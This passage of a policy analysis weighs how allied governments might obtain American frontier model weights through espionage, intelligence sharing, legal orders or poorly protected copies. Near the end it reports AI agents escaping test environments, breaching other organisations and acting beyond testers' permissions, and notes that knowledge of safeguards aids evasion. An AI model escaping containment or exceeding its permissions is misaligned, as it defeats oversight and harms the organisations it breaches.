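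These accounts allow a very rough estimate of how common attempts were. In 1996 the United States had about two dozen allies, counting NATO's 15 other members and partners such as Japan, Australia and Israel. Cooper describes the intelligence services of three allies, A, B and C, as stealing American technology or helping their firms obtain it. That is about one ally in eight, over a decade or more and across every kind of technology. The chance that a particular ally tries to take one company's weights in a particular year should be much lower. But the count omits any thefts that went unnoticed, and frontier weights may be a more tempting target than a chemical coating for missiles, both of which raise the estimate. A few percent a year seems reasonable for an ally with a strong domestic motive, but the record can't support a more precise estimate.

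### How the Five Eyes share

The Five Eyes grew out of a secret wartime alliance between British and American codebreakers, which the two countries extended into peacetime with a 1946 agreement (Reuters, *Factbox-What is the 'Five Eyes' intelligence-sharing alliance?*, 2025). Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined later. The NSA and GCHQ published the 1946 text in 2010, and it is more specific than the partnership's reputation suggests.

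The two sides agreed to exchange what they got from foreign communications, from raw intercepted traffic to decoded and translated messages. Either side could withhold material only if it asked for an exception and the other agreed, but it could withhold information about methods and techniques just by notifying the other. Each side also needed the other's agreement before dealing with third parties on these subjects. Neither could pass the intelligence to anyone who would exploit it commercially without the other's consent in each case.

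In practice, the agency that produces a piece of intelligence controls who else may see it. Britain, for example, needs American permission to pass an American report to Ukraine. This became a problem in March 2025, when the Trump administration suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine. France said it would keep supplying Kyiv with intelligence, but that Britain might find this difficult because of Five Eyes constraints.

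An American agency can also mark material NOFORN, which bars sharing it with any foreigner. On 20 July 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, ordered this marking for all material about the peace talks between Russia and Ukraine, according to Meduza's *U.S. stops sharing intelligence on Russia–Ukraine talks with Five Eyes allies* (2025), which cites CBS News. The order left the other four Five Eyes members with only what was already public. It did not cover operational military intelligence, including the data that helps Ukraine defend itself.

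Norway is not a member of the Five Eyes, but documents that Snowden leaked describe a larger group, SIGINT Seniors Europe, in which the Five Eyes cooperate with nine other European services, including those of Norway, Denmark, Germany, France and Belgium. These partners receive only the intelligence that specific arrangements give them. Membership of the larger group didn't stop GCHQ from spying on Belgium or the NSA from spying on Norwegian politicians.

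### Whether members spy on each other

The 1946 agreement underlying the Five Eyes does not quite bar members from spying on one another, though many people believe they never do. Its definition of foreign communications excludes those of the United States and the British Commonwealth, so the two sides did not agree to share intelligence about each other, but they could still have collected it.

In 2013 the *Guardian* published a more revealing document, a draft NSA directive from 2005. According to the draft, the partners had come to an understanding that neither government would target the other's people, but each reserved the right to do so alone when its national interest required it. NSA staff could seek approval for such an operation if telling the partner would harm American interests, or if the partner had already declined to cooperate. The NSA may never have adopted the directive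 in that form.

In another leaked document, the NSA told its own staff that it did not target Five Eyes partners, but could and often did target most partners outside the five. Together, these documents describe a real norm that allows exceptions. The norm is a reason to rate British or Australian espionage as less likely than espionage by a typical NATO member. It is much less reassuring about Norway or France, which it never covered. It also developed to protect people and their communications, and an agency lawyer could plausibly argue that model weights on a company's server are neither.

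### Partners that have limited sharing

Several partners cut back their cooperation with Washington in late 2025. Himes and Castro (2025), two members of the House Intelligence Committee, wrote to Gabbard about reports that Britain, the Netherlands and Colombia had limited intelligence sharing or intended to, qualifying the reports with "if true". They cited a CNN report that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence about suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean because it did not want to be complicit in American military strikes. *Dutch Reduction of Intel Sharing with U.S*, an analysis by the consultancy Grey Dynamics, dates the Dutch decision to October 2025, before the others, and reports that Canada was also having doubts.

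The cuts to intelligence sharing seem to have been narrow. Just Security explains that intelligence officers on both sides of the Atlantic think of sharing as a network of pipes and valves, in which a government can close one valve and leave the others open. Britain could withhold information about boats in the Caribbean and still exchange nearly everything it had about Russia.

Relations between Britain and Israel had also reached a low point by October 2026. In an opinion piece, *Election over, Israel-UK intelligence cooperation will thrive again*, Rogan (2026) expected intelligence cooperation to recover after Israel's election. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) describes a broader trend of American allies reassessing their intelligence needs and moving towards autonomy. The loss of trust goes back at least to the pause in American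 intelligence sharing with Ukraine. Just Security warned that the pause could lead other partners to share less with Washington or to leak American intelligence to Kyiv.

This trend makes these governments more likely to steal model weights, though none has turned hostile and withholding a report is far less serious than stealing a model. A government that wants to rely less on American intelligence will probably also want to rely less on American AI, and having a copy of the weights is one way to do that. It also has less to lose by getting caught if the United States shares less with it.

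### Whether a partner that can ask would steal

One argument for not counting close allies as threat actors is that they can ask for what they need instead of stealing it. This argument has some merit. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) describes how the British and American AI safety institutes, both since renamed, signed an agreement to work together and began testing models from three leading companies before release. If British officials want to know whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, they can test it with the developer's cooperation. Many of a friendly government's legitimate questions can be answered this way, without a copy of the weights.

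The argument that allies can ask instead of stealing is weaker for model weights. British intelligence can ask the NSA, but the NSA doesn't own the models, and either the companies that do or the White House may refuse. France met both kinds of refusal over Crypto AG. In 1967, French intelligence offered to buy the company together with the Germans, and the founder turned them down. When the Germans returned two years later and asked the CIA to join them, the CIA agreed on condition that the French were "shut out". An ally that can ask still has a reason to steal what its friends refuse to share, and frontier weights are among the things they are most likely to refuse.

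Asking also reveals an ally's interest, which skilled spying would conceal. A refused request would alert both the developer and the American government, which might then watch that ally more closely. The 2005 draft directive shows that NSA officials had considered what to do if a partner said no, and one option was to go ahead alone.

It can be hard to tell afterwards whether an ally was spying on a country or working with its intelligence services. In 2016 Alexander De Croo, the Belgian minister responsible for telecoms, wondered aloud whether Belgium's own intelligence services had given the British permission to hack Belgacom.

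Britain's dependence on American intelligence is a better reason to expect restraint. The intelligence its agencies constantly receive is probably worth more to them than any one model, and stealing a model could put that access at risk. But the Pollard case suggests that the United States may punish the agent and keep the partnership. Jonathan Pollard spent 30 years in prison for spying for Israel, and intelligence cooperation between the United States and Israel survived.

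### Secrets with more than one holder

The opposite argument is that sharing itself is the danger, because every partner that receives a secret can lose it. The big espionage cases support this well. In each of the three political cases, journalists learned much about one country's operation from another country's people or documents.

The CIA wrote its classified history of Crypto AG after 2000, with help from German intelligence. The Germans apparently received a copy around 2005, and GPDel found that the media obtained this version, together with German papers. Snowden exposed GCHQ's operation at Belgacom through British documents he had obtained while working for the Americans. According to VRT NWS, some of the documents related to a 2011 meeting of all five partners, so agencies in at least five countries may have known about the operation. The nine people who told DR how the NSA had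 spied on European politicians had access to Danish secrets.

These examples are biased because operations that nobody leaked are missing from the record. Sharing a secret also increases the number of people who might object to it, as some Danish officials evidently did. Still, close relations between the agencies did not prevent the leaks in these cases, and the originator's rules on further release did not stop someone who had decided to ignore them.

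Weights have already leaked in a similar way after private companies, rather than governments, shared them with outsiders. RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024. Meta had given its weights to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online within about a week. Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

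If the United States shares more with an ally, the ally has less reason to steal, but sharing can also create more copies of the weights that could be stolen. Which effect is larger depends on what the United States shares. Access to a model that stays on the developer's machines reduces the ally's motive to steal without creating another copy, so it is nearly always better than handing over the weights.

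### Whether weights would travel through these channels

The 1946 UKUSA agreement does not oblige an agency to share model weights. It covers intelligence from foreign communications, which does not include a model trained by an American company. The clause on methods and techniques is more relevant, because an agency might use a model to translate or sort intercepted messages, but that clause allows either side to withhold information.

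The public documents about the Five Eyes mostly predate frontier models, so they cannot show whether the agencies exchange weights today. If they do, the arrangement is almost certainly classified. Older cases show that allied agencies share software as well as reports. In the malware at Belgacom, investigators found the names "Daredevil" and "Warriorpride", which Snowden's documents identify as belonging to a hacking tool that GCHQ and the NSA both used. Basic Thinking reports that the NSA gave the Danes its search program XKeyscore in return for the use of Danish infrastructure. An agency with a government copy of a model could likewise pass it to a partner, though it would usually have easier options, such as sending finished reports or letting the partner's analysts query the model remotely.

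Training on secret data could complicate this. Zelikow and colleagues expect that governments may need to fine-tune frontier models on classified information to develop countermeasures against dangerous AI. Suppose an American agency did so with intelligence from all five partners. Models can memorise parts of their training data, so the resulting weights might contain British and Australian secrets. Each partner could then claim a say in where the weights went and would have some reason to ask for a copy.

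Originator control would also work less well for model weights than for intelligence reports. A report is a fixed text with a marking on every page, and an official who finds a paragraph of it in the wrong place can often tell where it came from. Someone who holds a model's weights can produce new, unmarked text and code indefinitely. If a British ministry used an American model to write cyber tools and gave them to another government, the Americans might never learn that their model was used.

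## What a host government can obtain by law or physical control

A host government can order the people who run a data centre to help, send officers into the building, and forbid everyone involved to talk about it. It doesn't have to trick its way in, as GCHQ did with Belgacom's network. A suspicious employee can end a foreign spy's operation by reporting it, but may be breaking the law by reporting a secret legal order.

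### From an order to a working copy

The order has to reach a company that can comply with it, and several companies often share one data centre, as they do at Narvik. Nscale's technicians there can remove a server from the building but may be unable to log in to it. Brookings expects the risks of hosting abroad to depend partly on whether an American or a foreign cloud company operates the site. A foreign operator may find it harder to refuse its own government, but it may also have less to hand over.

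A careful developer encrypts its stored weights, so a seized drive is useless without the key. If local staff manage the keys, the host government can order them to hand the keys over. If the developer keeps the keys in California, the host has to pressure the developer itself or get the weights while the model is running.

Chips can't yet run a frontier model on encrypted weights at a useful speed, so the machine has to decrypt the weights before the model can answer. Someone who controls the machine may then be able to read the weights from memory or alter the software to save a copy. Some newer chips protect their memory even from the operator, although researchers with physical access have broken several such protections.

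Sending in soldiers to remove the servers would be a poor way to get weights, because the memory empties soon after the power goes off, leaving only valuable chips and encrypted drives. Seizure would more reliably give a host leverage than a copy of the model. An article that the Carnegie Endowment published in December 2024 warns that a host could seize data centres if its officials believed major AI breakthroughs were imminent, and compares this to Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956. The article is about the Gulf states and counts the other Five Eyes members among the trusted allies. But it also warns that physical access makes weights easier to steal, and that applies to any host, because a quiet order to someone with administrator rights would work as well in Norway as in Saudi Arabia.

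If a government gives its order to the local operator rather than the developer, and the operator has to keep it secret, the developer sees only side effects, such as a server dropping off the network or an unexplained administrator account. Data centres replace faulty machines all the time, so one missing server is weak evidence. Limits on outgoing data, like Anthropic's, may not help if somebody copies the weights to a drive and carries it out of the building.

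### Britain's notices and warrants

In Britain, the government would probably use two powers together, a technical capability notice and a warrant. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can give a company a notice that makes it maintain the ability to help with future warrants. The notice can require the company to remove encryption applied by it or on its behalf. The minister must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner, a senior judge, must approve it. *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) explains that a notice doesn't itself authorise surveillance, so the government still needs a warrant to collect anything.

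The warrant most likely to reach model weights is one for equipment interference, which mostly means hacking. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* as originally enacted, such a warrant can cover all the equipment in a particular location and can seek communications, equipment data or "any other information", which could plausibly include the weights. An interception warrant covers communications, so it would reach users' prompts and the model's answers but is unlikely to reach the model itself. A minister must personally decide to issue an equipment interference warrant, and a Judicial Commissioner must approve the decision except in urgent cases.

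An intelligence service can hack any equipment this warrant covers, but only telecommunications operators have a legal duty to help. *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions* of the same Act defines an operator very broadly. A communication can be a signal between a person and a thing, which describes a chatbot prompt fairly well, and the government's *Communications data code of practice* confirms that cloud-based services count. A data centre that serves users is probably covered, but one that only trains models would be harder to fit into the definition.

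The permitted purposes are narrower. An intelligence service can get the warrant for national security, for serious crime, or for Britain's economic well-being where that also bears on national security. The economic purpose applies only to information about the acts or intentions of people outside the British Islands, and model weights fit that description poorly. A minister therefore could not lawfully use the power just to help a struggling British AI company, as Country B's intelligence service did for its computer firm. A minister who thought Britain's security depended on having its own frontier model might have a stronger case.

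A data centre in Britain also makes these powers easier to enforce. The government can serve a notice or a warrant on a company abroad, but for equipment interference, it can ask a court to enforce the duty to help only against someone in the United Kingdom. An American developer could therefore refuse with little legal risk if it had no British presence, but not if it had staff and servers there.

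British law can also reach systems abroad, because a company counts as an operator if it controls its system from the United Kingdom. If Nscale runs Narvik from Britain, for example, British officials might be able to demand the company's help there, and a developer with weights at Narvik would have to consider both the British and Norwegian governments.

### The order to Apple

The best-known notice concerns user data. Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the encryption keys for iCloud accounts on users' own devices, so Apple can't read the accounts even when given a lawful request. In February 2025, *The Washington Post* reported that the British government had ordered Apple to maintain access to these accounts. Apple stopped offering the feature in Britain that month and challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. According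 to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, a later court filing stated that the order covered iCloud customers anywhere in the world.

The order caused a dispute between Britain and the United States. Donald Trump compared it to "something that you hear about with China", and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. In October the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. Keenan and Basri think the government either withdrew and reissued the notice or changed it substantially under American pressure. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

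On 19 November 2026 the tribunal's three judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), confirmed that Apple had received the notice, rejecting the government's argument that confirming it would damage national security. Officials had refused to confirm or deny the notice for almost two years, according to Martin (2026) in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. The judges have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. A hearing on that question should take place in the first half of 2027.

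Nothing public suggests that Britain asked for Apple's own software or AI models, so the case is weak evidence that it would demand weights. It is better evidence of how a dispute over weights might unfold. American pressure at the highest level seems to have changed the order without ending it, even though Britain is one of the United States' closest allies.

Apple could also respond by withdrawing a feature. A developer could similarly try to move its weights out of the country, and it might have time, because a minister must consult a company before giving it a notice. But the minister has to consult only the company that will receive the notice, which may be the data-centre operator rather than the developer. An equipment interference warrant might come without warning.

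### Norway's search power

Under Norway's Criminal Procedure Act, police searching a computer system can order anyone who deals with it to give them the information they need to get in, such as passwords or keys. A court normally has to approve the search, but a prosecutor can authorise it when delay would be risky. Police can then seize what they think may be evidence, which could in principle include a model.

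The police are much more likely to use this power to get user data than weights. They can use it only when they suspect an offence that carries a prison sentence, and in most cases they would want to know what the suspect typed. They might want the weights if a model had itself done something harmful, such as breaking into a hospital's network, and investigators needed to reproduce its behaviour. Even then, a technician at Narvik can't give them a key that only the developer holds. A criminal case would also be a poor pretext for a government that wanted the model for its own use, since prosecutors may have to account for their evidence in court.

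### The EU's power to evaluate models

The EU's power is the only one of the three that explicitly covers weights. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, an online edition of that part of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check a company's compliance with the Act when the information the Office already has is insufficient, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* identifies access to the model itself as the most significant part of this power.

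Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026), evaluators' access can include the model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission may also require the company to switch off logging of the evaluators' access, as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality.

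No judge approves the request beforehand, though a company can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU courts. The access must be appropriate to the evaluation's purpose. It need not involve a copy, since evaluators could examine the weights on the developer's own machines. Outside experts must keep what they see confidential and follow security protocols, and the company can object to an expert who doesn't meet the criteria. But with logging off, the developer would find it hard to tell whether an evaluator had copied the weights or only examined them.

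This power hardly depends on where the data centre is. The AI Act applies to companies that put models on the EU market, so a developer can't avoid an evaluation by keeping its weights in Texas. The Commission has no police to enter the data centre, but it can fine a company that refuses an evaluation up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that thought its weights were worth more than that could pay the fine or leave the market.

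The Commission marked the July rules as relevant to the European Economic Area (EEA), which includes Norway, but EU rules bind Norway only once the area's members have added them to the EEA agreement.

The AI Office seems less likely than a national intelligence service to misuse a model deliberately. Its staff have a regulatory job to do and no obvious reason to run the model afterwards. The greater danger is that an evaluator with legitimate access is careless or works for someone else.

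### Whether lawful access is an attack

The British government defends its powers by arguing that a judge can authorise the police to enter a criminal's home or open a parcel, and that the online world is no different. People who protect their homes against burglars don't usually plan to keep the police out too. The developer also chose to do business in the country and could have read its laws first. British law requires the authorities to make as few copies as they need of material they obtain by equipment interference, store them securely, and destroy them when the grounds for keeping them end, protections that GCHQ did not offer Belgacom. A company may defend itself against spies however it likes, but it can't promise its customers that it will defy the courts.

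That last point is a strong objection to treating a court order exactly like a break-in. The developer is still free to arrange its systems in advance so that local staff have nothing useful to hand over, as Apple did for iCloud when it left the keys with its users. The British government evidently objected to that arrangement itself, so even a lawful precaution can lead to a dispute with the host.

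The opposing argument is that the developer loses control of the copy whether or not a judge signed the order. The comparison with a house search is also weaker here, because a homeowner can see which items the police took and ask for them back, but a developer can't check that a ministry has deleted every copy of a file. The British safeguards are weaker once material goes abroad. Before giving it to another country, the minister must see that similar protections will apply "to such extent (if any)" as the minister considers appropriate. Britain could therefore lawfully pass the weights to a third country with hardly any conditions.

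Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check how a government uses these powers. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a company that receives a notice, and anyone who works for it, must not reveal the notice's existence without the minister's permission. In the Apple case, the government first wanted to keep the lawsuit itself secret. The tribunal held part of the September 2026 hearing without Apple, and a lawyer appointed to assist the judges argued for the absent parties. According to a letter from two members of Congress, Britain let Apple brief the American vice president and attorney general but barred it from giving Congress further details. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* describes a separate case challenging the system's lawfulness and secrecy.

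The tribunal twice ruled against the government on secrecy, which is evidence that judicial oversight works. But the public learned of the order through a leak, and Apple had the money and a strong commercial reason to sue. A small data-centre company that received a notice about a customer's weights would have less money and less reason to sue. Judges also depend on what officials tell them, and Keenan and Basri point out that the Security Service, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, gave false evidence to a court in another recent case.

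Legal orders belong in a threat model, as the opposing side argues, because a threat model is a plan for preventing losses. But an allied host is not on the same level as a rival state. Purpose limits and judicial approval make some misuse less likely, and there seems to be no public case of an allied government compelling a developer to hand over frontier weights. The secrecy rules weaken that evidence, though, because they could keep such a case from becoming public. A developer could reasonably plan for compelled access at each foreign site while treating the host government as an unlikely adversary.

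The US government has comparable power over American companies. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider must hand over customers' communications and records that it controls, even if it stores them in Norway. The law mainly covers user data, but American officials have many other ways to press developers for weights, because the developers' headquarters and executives are in the United States. An ally can fairly object to being called a threat actor for having powers that the United States also has. Still, an American developer can't avoid American law, but it can limit its exposure to Norwegian law by choosing which models to send to Narvik.

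## Government copies and how well they are protected

A rival state that wants a model's weights will probably try to steal the copy that is easiest to reach, which a well-meaning ally may hold. The added risk of a leak from government copies depends on how many there are and how well each ally protects its own.

### Extra copies

One of RAND's 38 attack vectors is "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data". Someone may make a copy on purpose, such as a backup, that the security team doesn't know about or protects badly. A copy may also stay behind by accident, such as a file left over from training, and be forgotten. In one example, a thief stole a laptop from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs that held records on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. In another, a worker at Heathrow Airport dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street in 2017. It held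 details of security patrols, camera locations and plans for protecting the Queen.

A developer that gives a ministry a copy of its model weights at least knows that the copy exists, but it can't inspect the ministry's servers or see who logs in to them. Even at SL2, a fairly low security level, RAND recommends that developers keep all copies on a small number of monitored systems, because many other protections depend on that. A ministry's copy is outside those systems, and the ministry is likely to make more. Officials who rely on the model will want a backup, a test server and perhaps a version fine-tuned on their own documents, each with a full set of weights.

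Suppose that a developer's own copy has a 5 percent chance of theft in a given year, and that three allied governments each hold a copy with a 10 percent chance. The numbers are invented, and for now the four risks are independent. The developer's copy gets through the year safely with probability 0.95 and each government copy with probability 0.9. The chance that a thief gets at least one of them is

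1 − 0.95 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.31, or 31 percent.

The three extra copies raise the yearly risk of theft from 5 percent to 31 percent, although each is only twice as likely to be stolen as the original. Over two years, the risk would be about 52 percent, compared with 10 percent for the developer's copy alone.

This can happen even if the governments aren't careless. The next table keeps the developer's risk at 5 percent and varies the risk for each of the three government copies.

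| Yearly risk for each government copy | Chance that a thief gets at least one copy |
|---|---|
| No government copies | 5% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 31% |

Even if every ministry were five times as secure as the developer, the total risk would rise by more than half. Extra copies therefore remain a concern even if governments protect secrets better than companies do, because the developer keeps its own copy too.

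### When the risks are linked

The four risks are unlikely to be independent. If all the holders use the same server software, one unknown flaw could expose every copy at once. Suppose a shared flaw has a 4 percent chance each year of letting a thief take all four copies, and the separate risks shrink so that each copy's total annual risk stays at 5 or 10 percent. The chance of losing at least one copy in a year falls from 31 percent to about 22 percent, because more of the thefts happen in the same years. A rival that already has the weights gains nothing from a second copy.

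If the risks overlapped completely, the figure would be 10 percent, the same as for the weakest copy alone. It could be at most 35 percent, the sum of the four risks, and only if no two thefts ever happened in the same year. The result depends a lot on how similar the holders' systems are, but under these assumptions the extra copies at least double the risk.

Links between the holders can also raise the risk to each one, since a thief who gets into one system may find a way into the next. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work on Anthropic's security team, gives the example of the F-35 fighter. He describes how Chinese hackers broke into some of the less secure companies on the project, used that access to reach others, and stole many of the plans, even though the American government had strong reasons to protect them.

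In 2016 an intruder took about 30 gigabytes of data on the F-35 and other military equipment from an Australian subcontractor that had around 50 employees and still used default passwords on some systems. The data wasn't classified, but it was sensitive enough for American export rules to restrict it. Australian officials did not publicly identify the thief. Australia, a close ally, had no wish to give away the jet's details, but a small company there lost some of the technology the United States had shared.

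### What governments have lost

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, disclosed one of the worst known government breaches. Ladish attributes it to Chinese state hackers and says they took 22 million records and many fingerprints. The records included security clearance applications, which ask about debts, past relationships and foreign contacts.

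Allied governments have had similar trouble. In July 2023 Norway discovered that attackers had been using a previously unknown flaw in phone-management software since at least April to get into a platform shared by 12 ministries. The prime minister's office and the defence, justice and foreign ministries used a different platform and were not affected. In January 2026 attackers used another flaw in such software to break into a service run by Valtori, the Finnish government's IT provider. They may have obtained the work contact details of up to 50,000 employees, including people whose agencies no longer used the service, because the system had only marked old records as deleted without erasing them. A ministry could likewise believe it had deleted a model while still holding a copy.

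In Britain's worst recent case, a Ministry of Defence official emailed out a spreadsheet in February 2022 that he thought contained about 150 entries. It had details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many of them at risk from the Taliban because they had worked with British forces. The ministry learned of the leak in August 2023, when someone posted part of the list on Facebook. It then obtained a court order that kept both the leak and the order itself secret until July 2025. The government wanted to protect the people on the list, but it kept a serious loss quiet for nearly two years, and a ministry that lost a model might likewise not tell the developer.

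All of these were ordinary office systems, and several terabytes of weights are too large to email. Losses from intelligence agencies are a better guide to how a government would guard something it knew was valuable. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools. How the group got them is still not publicly known. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 used one of the tools and, according to RAND, infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, including some in Britain's health service.

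WikiLeaks published a large set of CIA hacking tools in March 2017. The CIA found in its own review that an employee had taken at least 180 gigabytes of data, and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes. The employee may therefore have taken as much data as a frontier model contains. The CIA also admitted that it might never have noticed the theft if the employee had given the data to a rival state instead of publishing it.

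The leaker in the third American case needed very little skill. Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained computer systems and had a Top Secret clearance. He posted classified documents, many of them about the war in Ukraine, on the chat service Discord, and the FBI arrested him in April 2023. Air Force investigators later found that some of his superiors had noticed him looking at intelligence he didn't need for his job and had failed to report it properly.

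These cases allow a rough check on the invented 10 percent. Between 2005 and 2024, the NSA and the CIA had three known losses of extremely valuable material: Snowden's documents and the two sets of hacking tools. Three losses in 40 agency-years is a rate of 7.5 percent per agency per year. This probably overstates the risk to any particular file, since each agency had a huge number of secrets and lost only some. But it leaves out undiscovered thefts, and few allied ministries can spend as much on security as the NSA. A risk of 10 percent a year seems plausible for a badly protected copy and too high for a well-guarded one.

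### Isolated networks and vetted staff

The best reply to this list is that governments also run some of the most secure computer systems in the world. Their classified networks have no intended connection to the internet, and their users have passed background checks and can go to prison for mishandling what they see. RAND's top security level, SL5, calls for protection equivalent to the American rules for Top Secret intelligence. A company that wants to reach SL5 would have to copy what governments already do, and would probably need their help. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) makes the related argument that Washington must treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility.

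Isolated networks are not always completely isolated. Many Secret and Top Secret networks automatically test whether data can get out to the internet. One expert told RAND that unintended communications happened on such networks about 300 times a year. This is one person's estimate, and it is unclear whether it refers to a single network or to many. A thief would also have to be ready to use an unintended connection when it occurred. The count suggests that the monitoring works, at least for the kinds of leak it is designed to detect.

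Attackers can also use portable devices to reach isolated networks. RAND cites research by the security company ESET, which found 17 families of malware that used USB devices this way over 15 years. ESET suspected that states were behind all of them, and many ran for years before anyone noticed.

Vetting also helps, but Teixeira, Snowden and the CIA employee had all passed it. The personnel-records breach weakened vetting further, because it gave China the forms that the government uses to spot people who are open to blackmail.

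### How the companies compare

AI companies started with much weaker security. According to Ladish, Anthropic's security team in 2022 had two people working part-time. It had grown to a few dozen by February 2024, when he guessed that most AI labs were between SL2 and SL3. That would leave them exposed even to moderately well-funded state operations. He expected that some state had already stolen weights from a lab, but gave no evidence. The companies have spent a lot on security since then, so his estimate is a poor guide to their current security.

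Still, AI companies have had embarrassing security failures in 2026. *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face did so by itself during testing. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* mentions that Anthropic also admitted its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from test environments and breached other organisations. A model escaping its test environment is different from a spy getting in to copy the weights, but preventing either depends on isolating a system properly, which these companies failed to do.

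A government laboratory had similar problems that summer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for dangers, ran 122 cybersecurity tests in late July. It recorded 19 actions by AI agents that went beyond what the testers had allowed, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. AISI found no real-world harm. The comparison isn't quite fair to either side, since a laboratory that looks for such behaviour and publishes what it finds will seem worse than one that doesn't.

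The best government networks are probably safer than any AI company's, and an ordinary ministry's are probably less safe. Where an ally would put a model depends on what it wants the model for. A model on a Top Secret network helps only the few officials who can use that network. If a government wanted thousands of civil servants to use the model, it would face strong pressure to move it to a platform more like the one Norway's 12 ministries shared.

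### What allied governments are known to have

No allied government has publicly confirmed that it holds the weights of an American frontier model, but this is only weak evidence that none does. When asked in Parliament which companies had given AISI early access to their models, the minister Kanishka Narayan replied in January 2026 that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A government could also get a copy through an ordinary purchase. Google offers its Gemini models on servers that customers can keep on their own premises, disconnected from the internet. Google designs these systems to protect the weights from the customer, but the weights would still be in the customer's building.

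Much more is public about testing. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three types. With black-box access, testers can only send the model prompts and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some information about the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. White-box access lets testers examine all of the model's internal calculations and retrain it. Outside testers often get only black-box access, and only for a short time. AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

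The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gets more access than an ordinary customer. It mentions "in-depth model access", including tools and details of safeguards that the companies don't publish. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that AISI and its American counterpart could test the company's systems at several stages of development. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* adds that the testers received internal security information and data about the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests.

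AISI's staff can do all of this remotely, without a copy of the weights in Britain. But a spy inside AISI could still learn how the safeguards work, and knowing that would make them easier to get around. Charnock and colleagues warn that testers with grey-box access may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture, which would also help a thief.

White-box access is the form of testing closest to handing over a model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, include reading the weights in this category. Their study, which Google supported, covers independent testers but not government regulators. Charnock and colleagues think a developer can let testers do some of the same analysis through a controlled interface, without giving them the weights directly. They caution that some of the tools for this are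 still too inefficient to use reliably on very large models.

This arrangement also depends on the developer's goodwill. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI was the only government body outside the United States that could test Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026. In September, Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of the testing of Mythos 5.1, although AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week earlier. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) lists as an open question whether the American government's unpublished framework for new models stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments. If remote access becomes unreliable, allies will have a stronger reason to want their own copies.

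### The copy at Los Alamos

OpenAI has treated its own government differently. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which designs American nuclear weapons, announced in January 2025 that OpenAI would install its latest reasoning models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. Venado moved to a classified network later that year and was running OpenAI's o3 model by the end of August, according to the laboratory. Researchers from two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the machine.

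A computer on a classified network can't query OpenAI's servers over the internet, so Venado must have a working copy of the weights. The model, o3, was also close to the frontier at the time. OpenAI had released it in April, and its successor, GPT-5, came out only three weeks before the laboratory's August announcement. Having the model on their own machine gave American weapons scientists more access than British testers, who had at most external access to such models.

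The same arithmetic applies to the copy at Los Alamos as to one in London or Oslo. The laboratory has guards, an isolated network and decades of experience protecting secrets, but it has still lost some. In 2006, police answering a call at a local trailer park found USB drives containing classified documents that a contractor's employee had taken home from the laboratory.

OpenAI evidently judged that the benefits of this copy outweighed the risk. Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, which also has classified networks and vetted staff, could reasonably ask for the same arrangement, and security alone might not justify a refusal. A developer could still point out that American authorities can inspect Los Alamos and prosecute anyone who steals from it, but would need British cooperation to do either in Britain.

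## Political change after the weights have arrived

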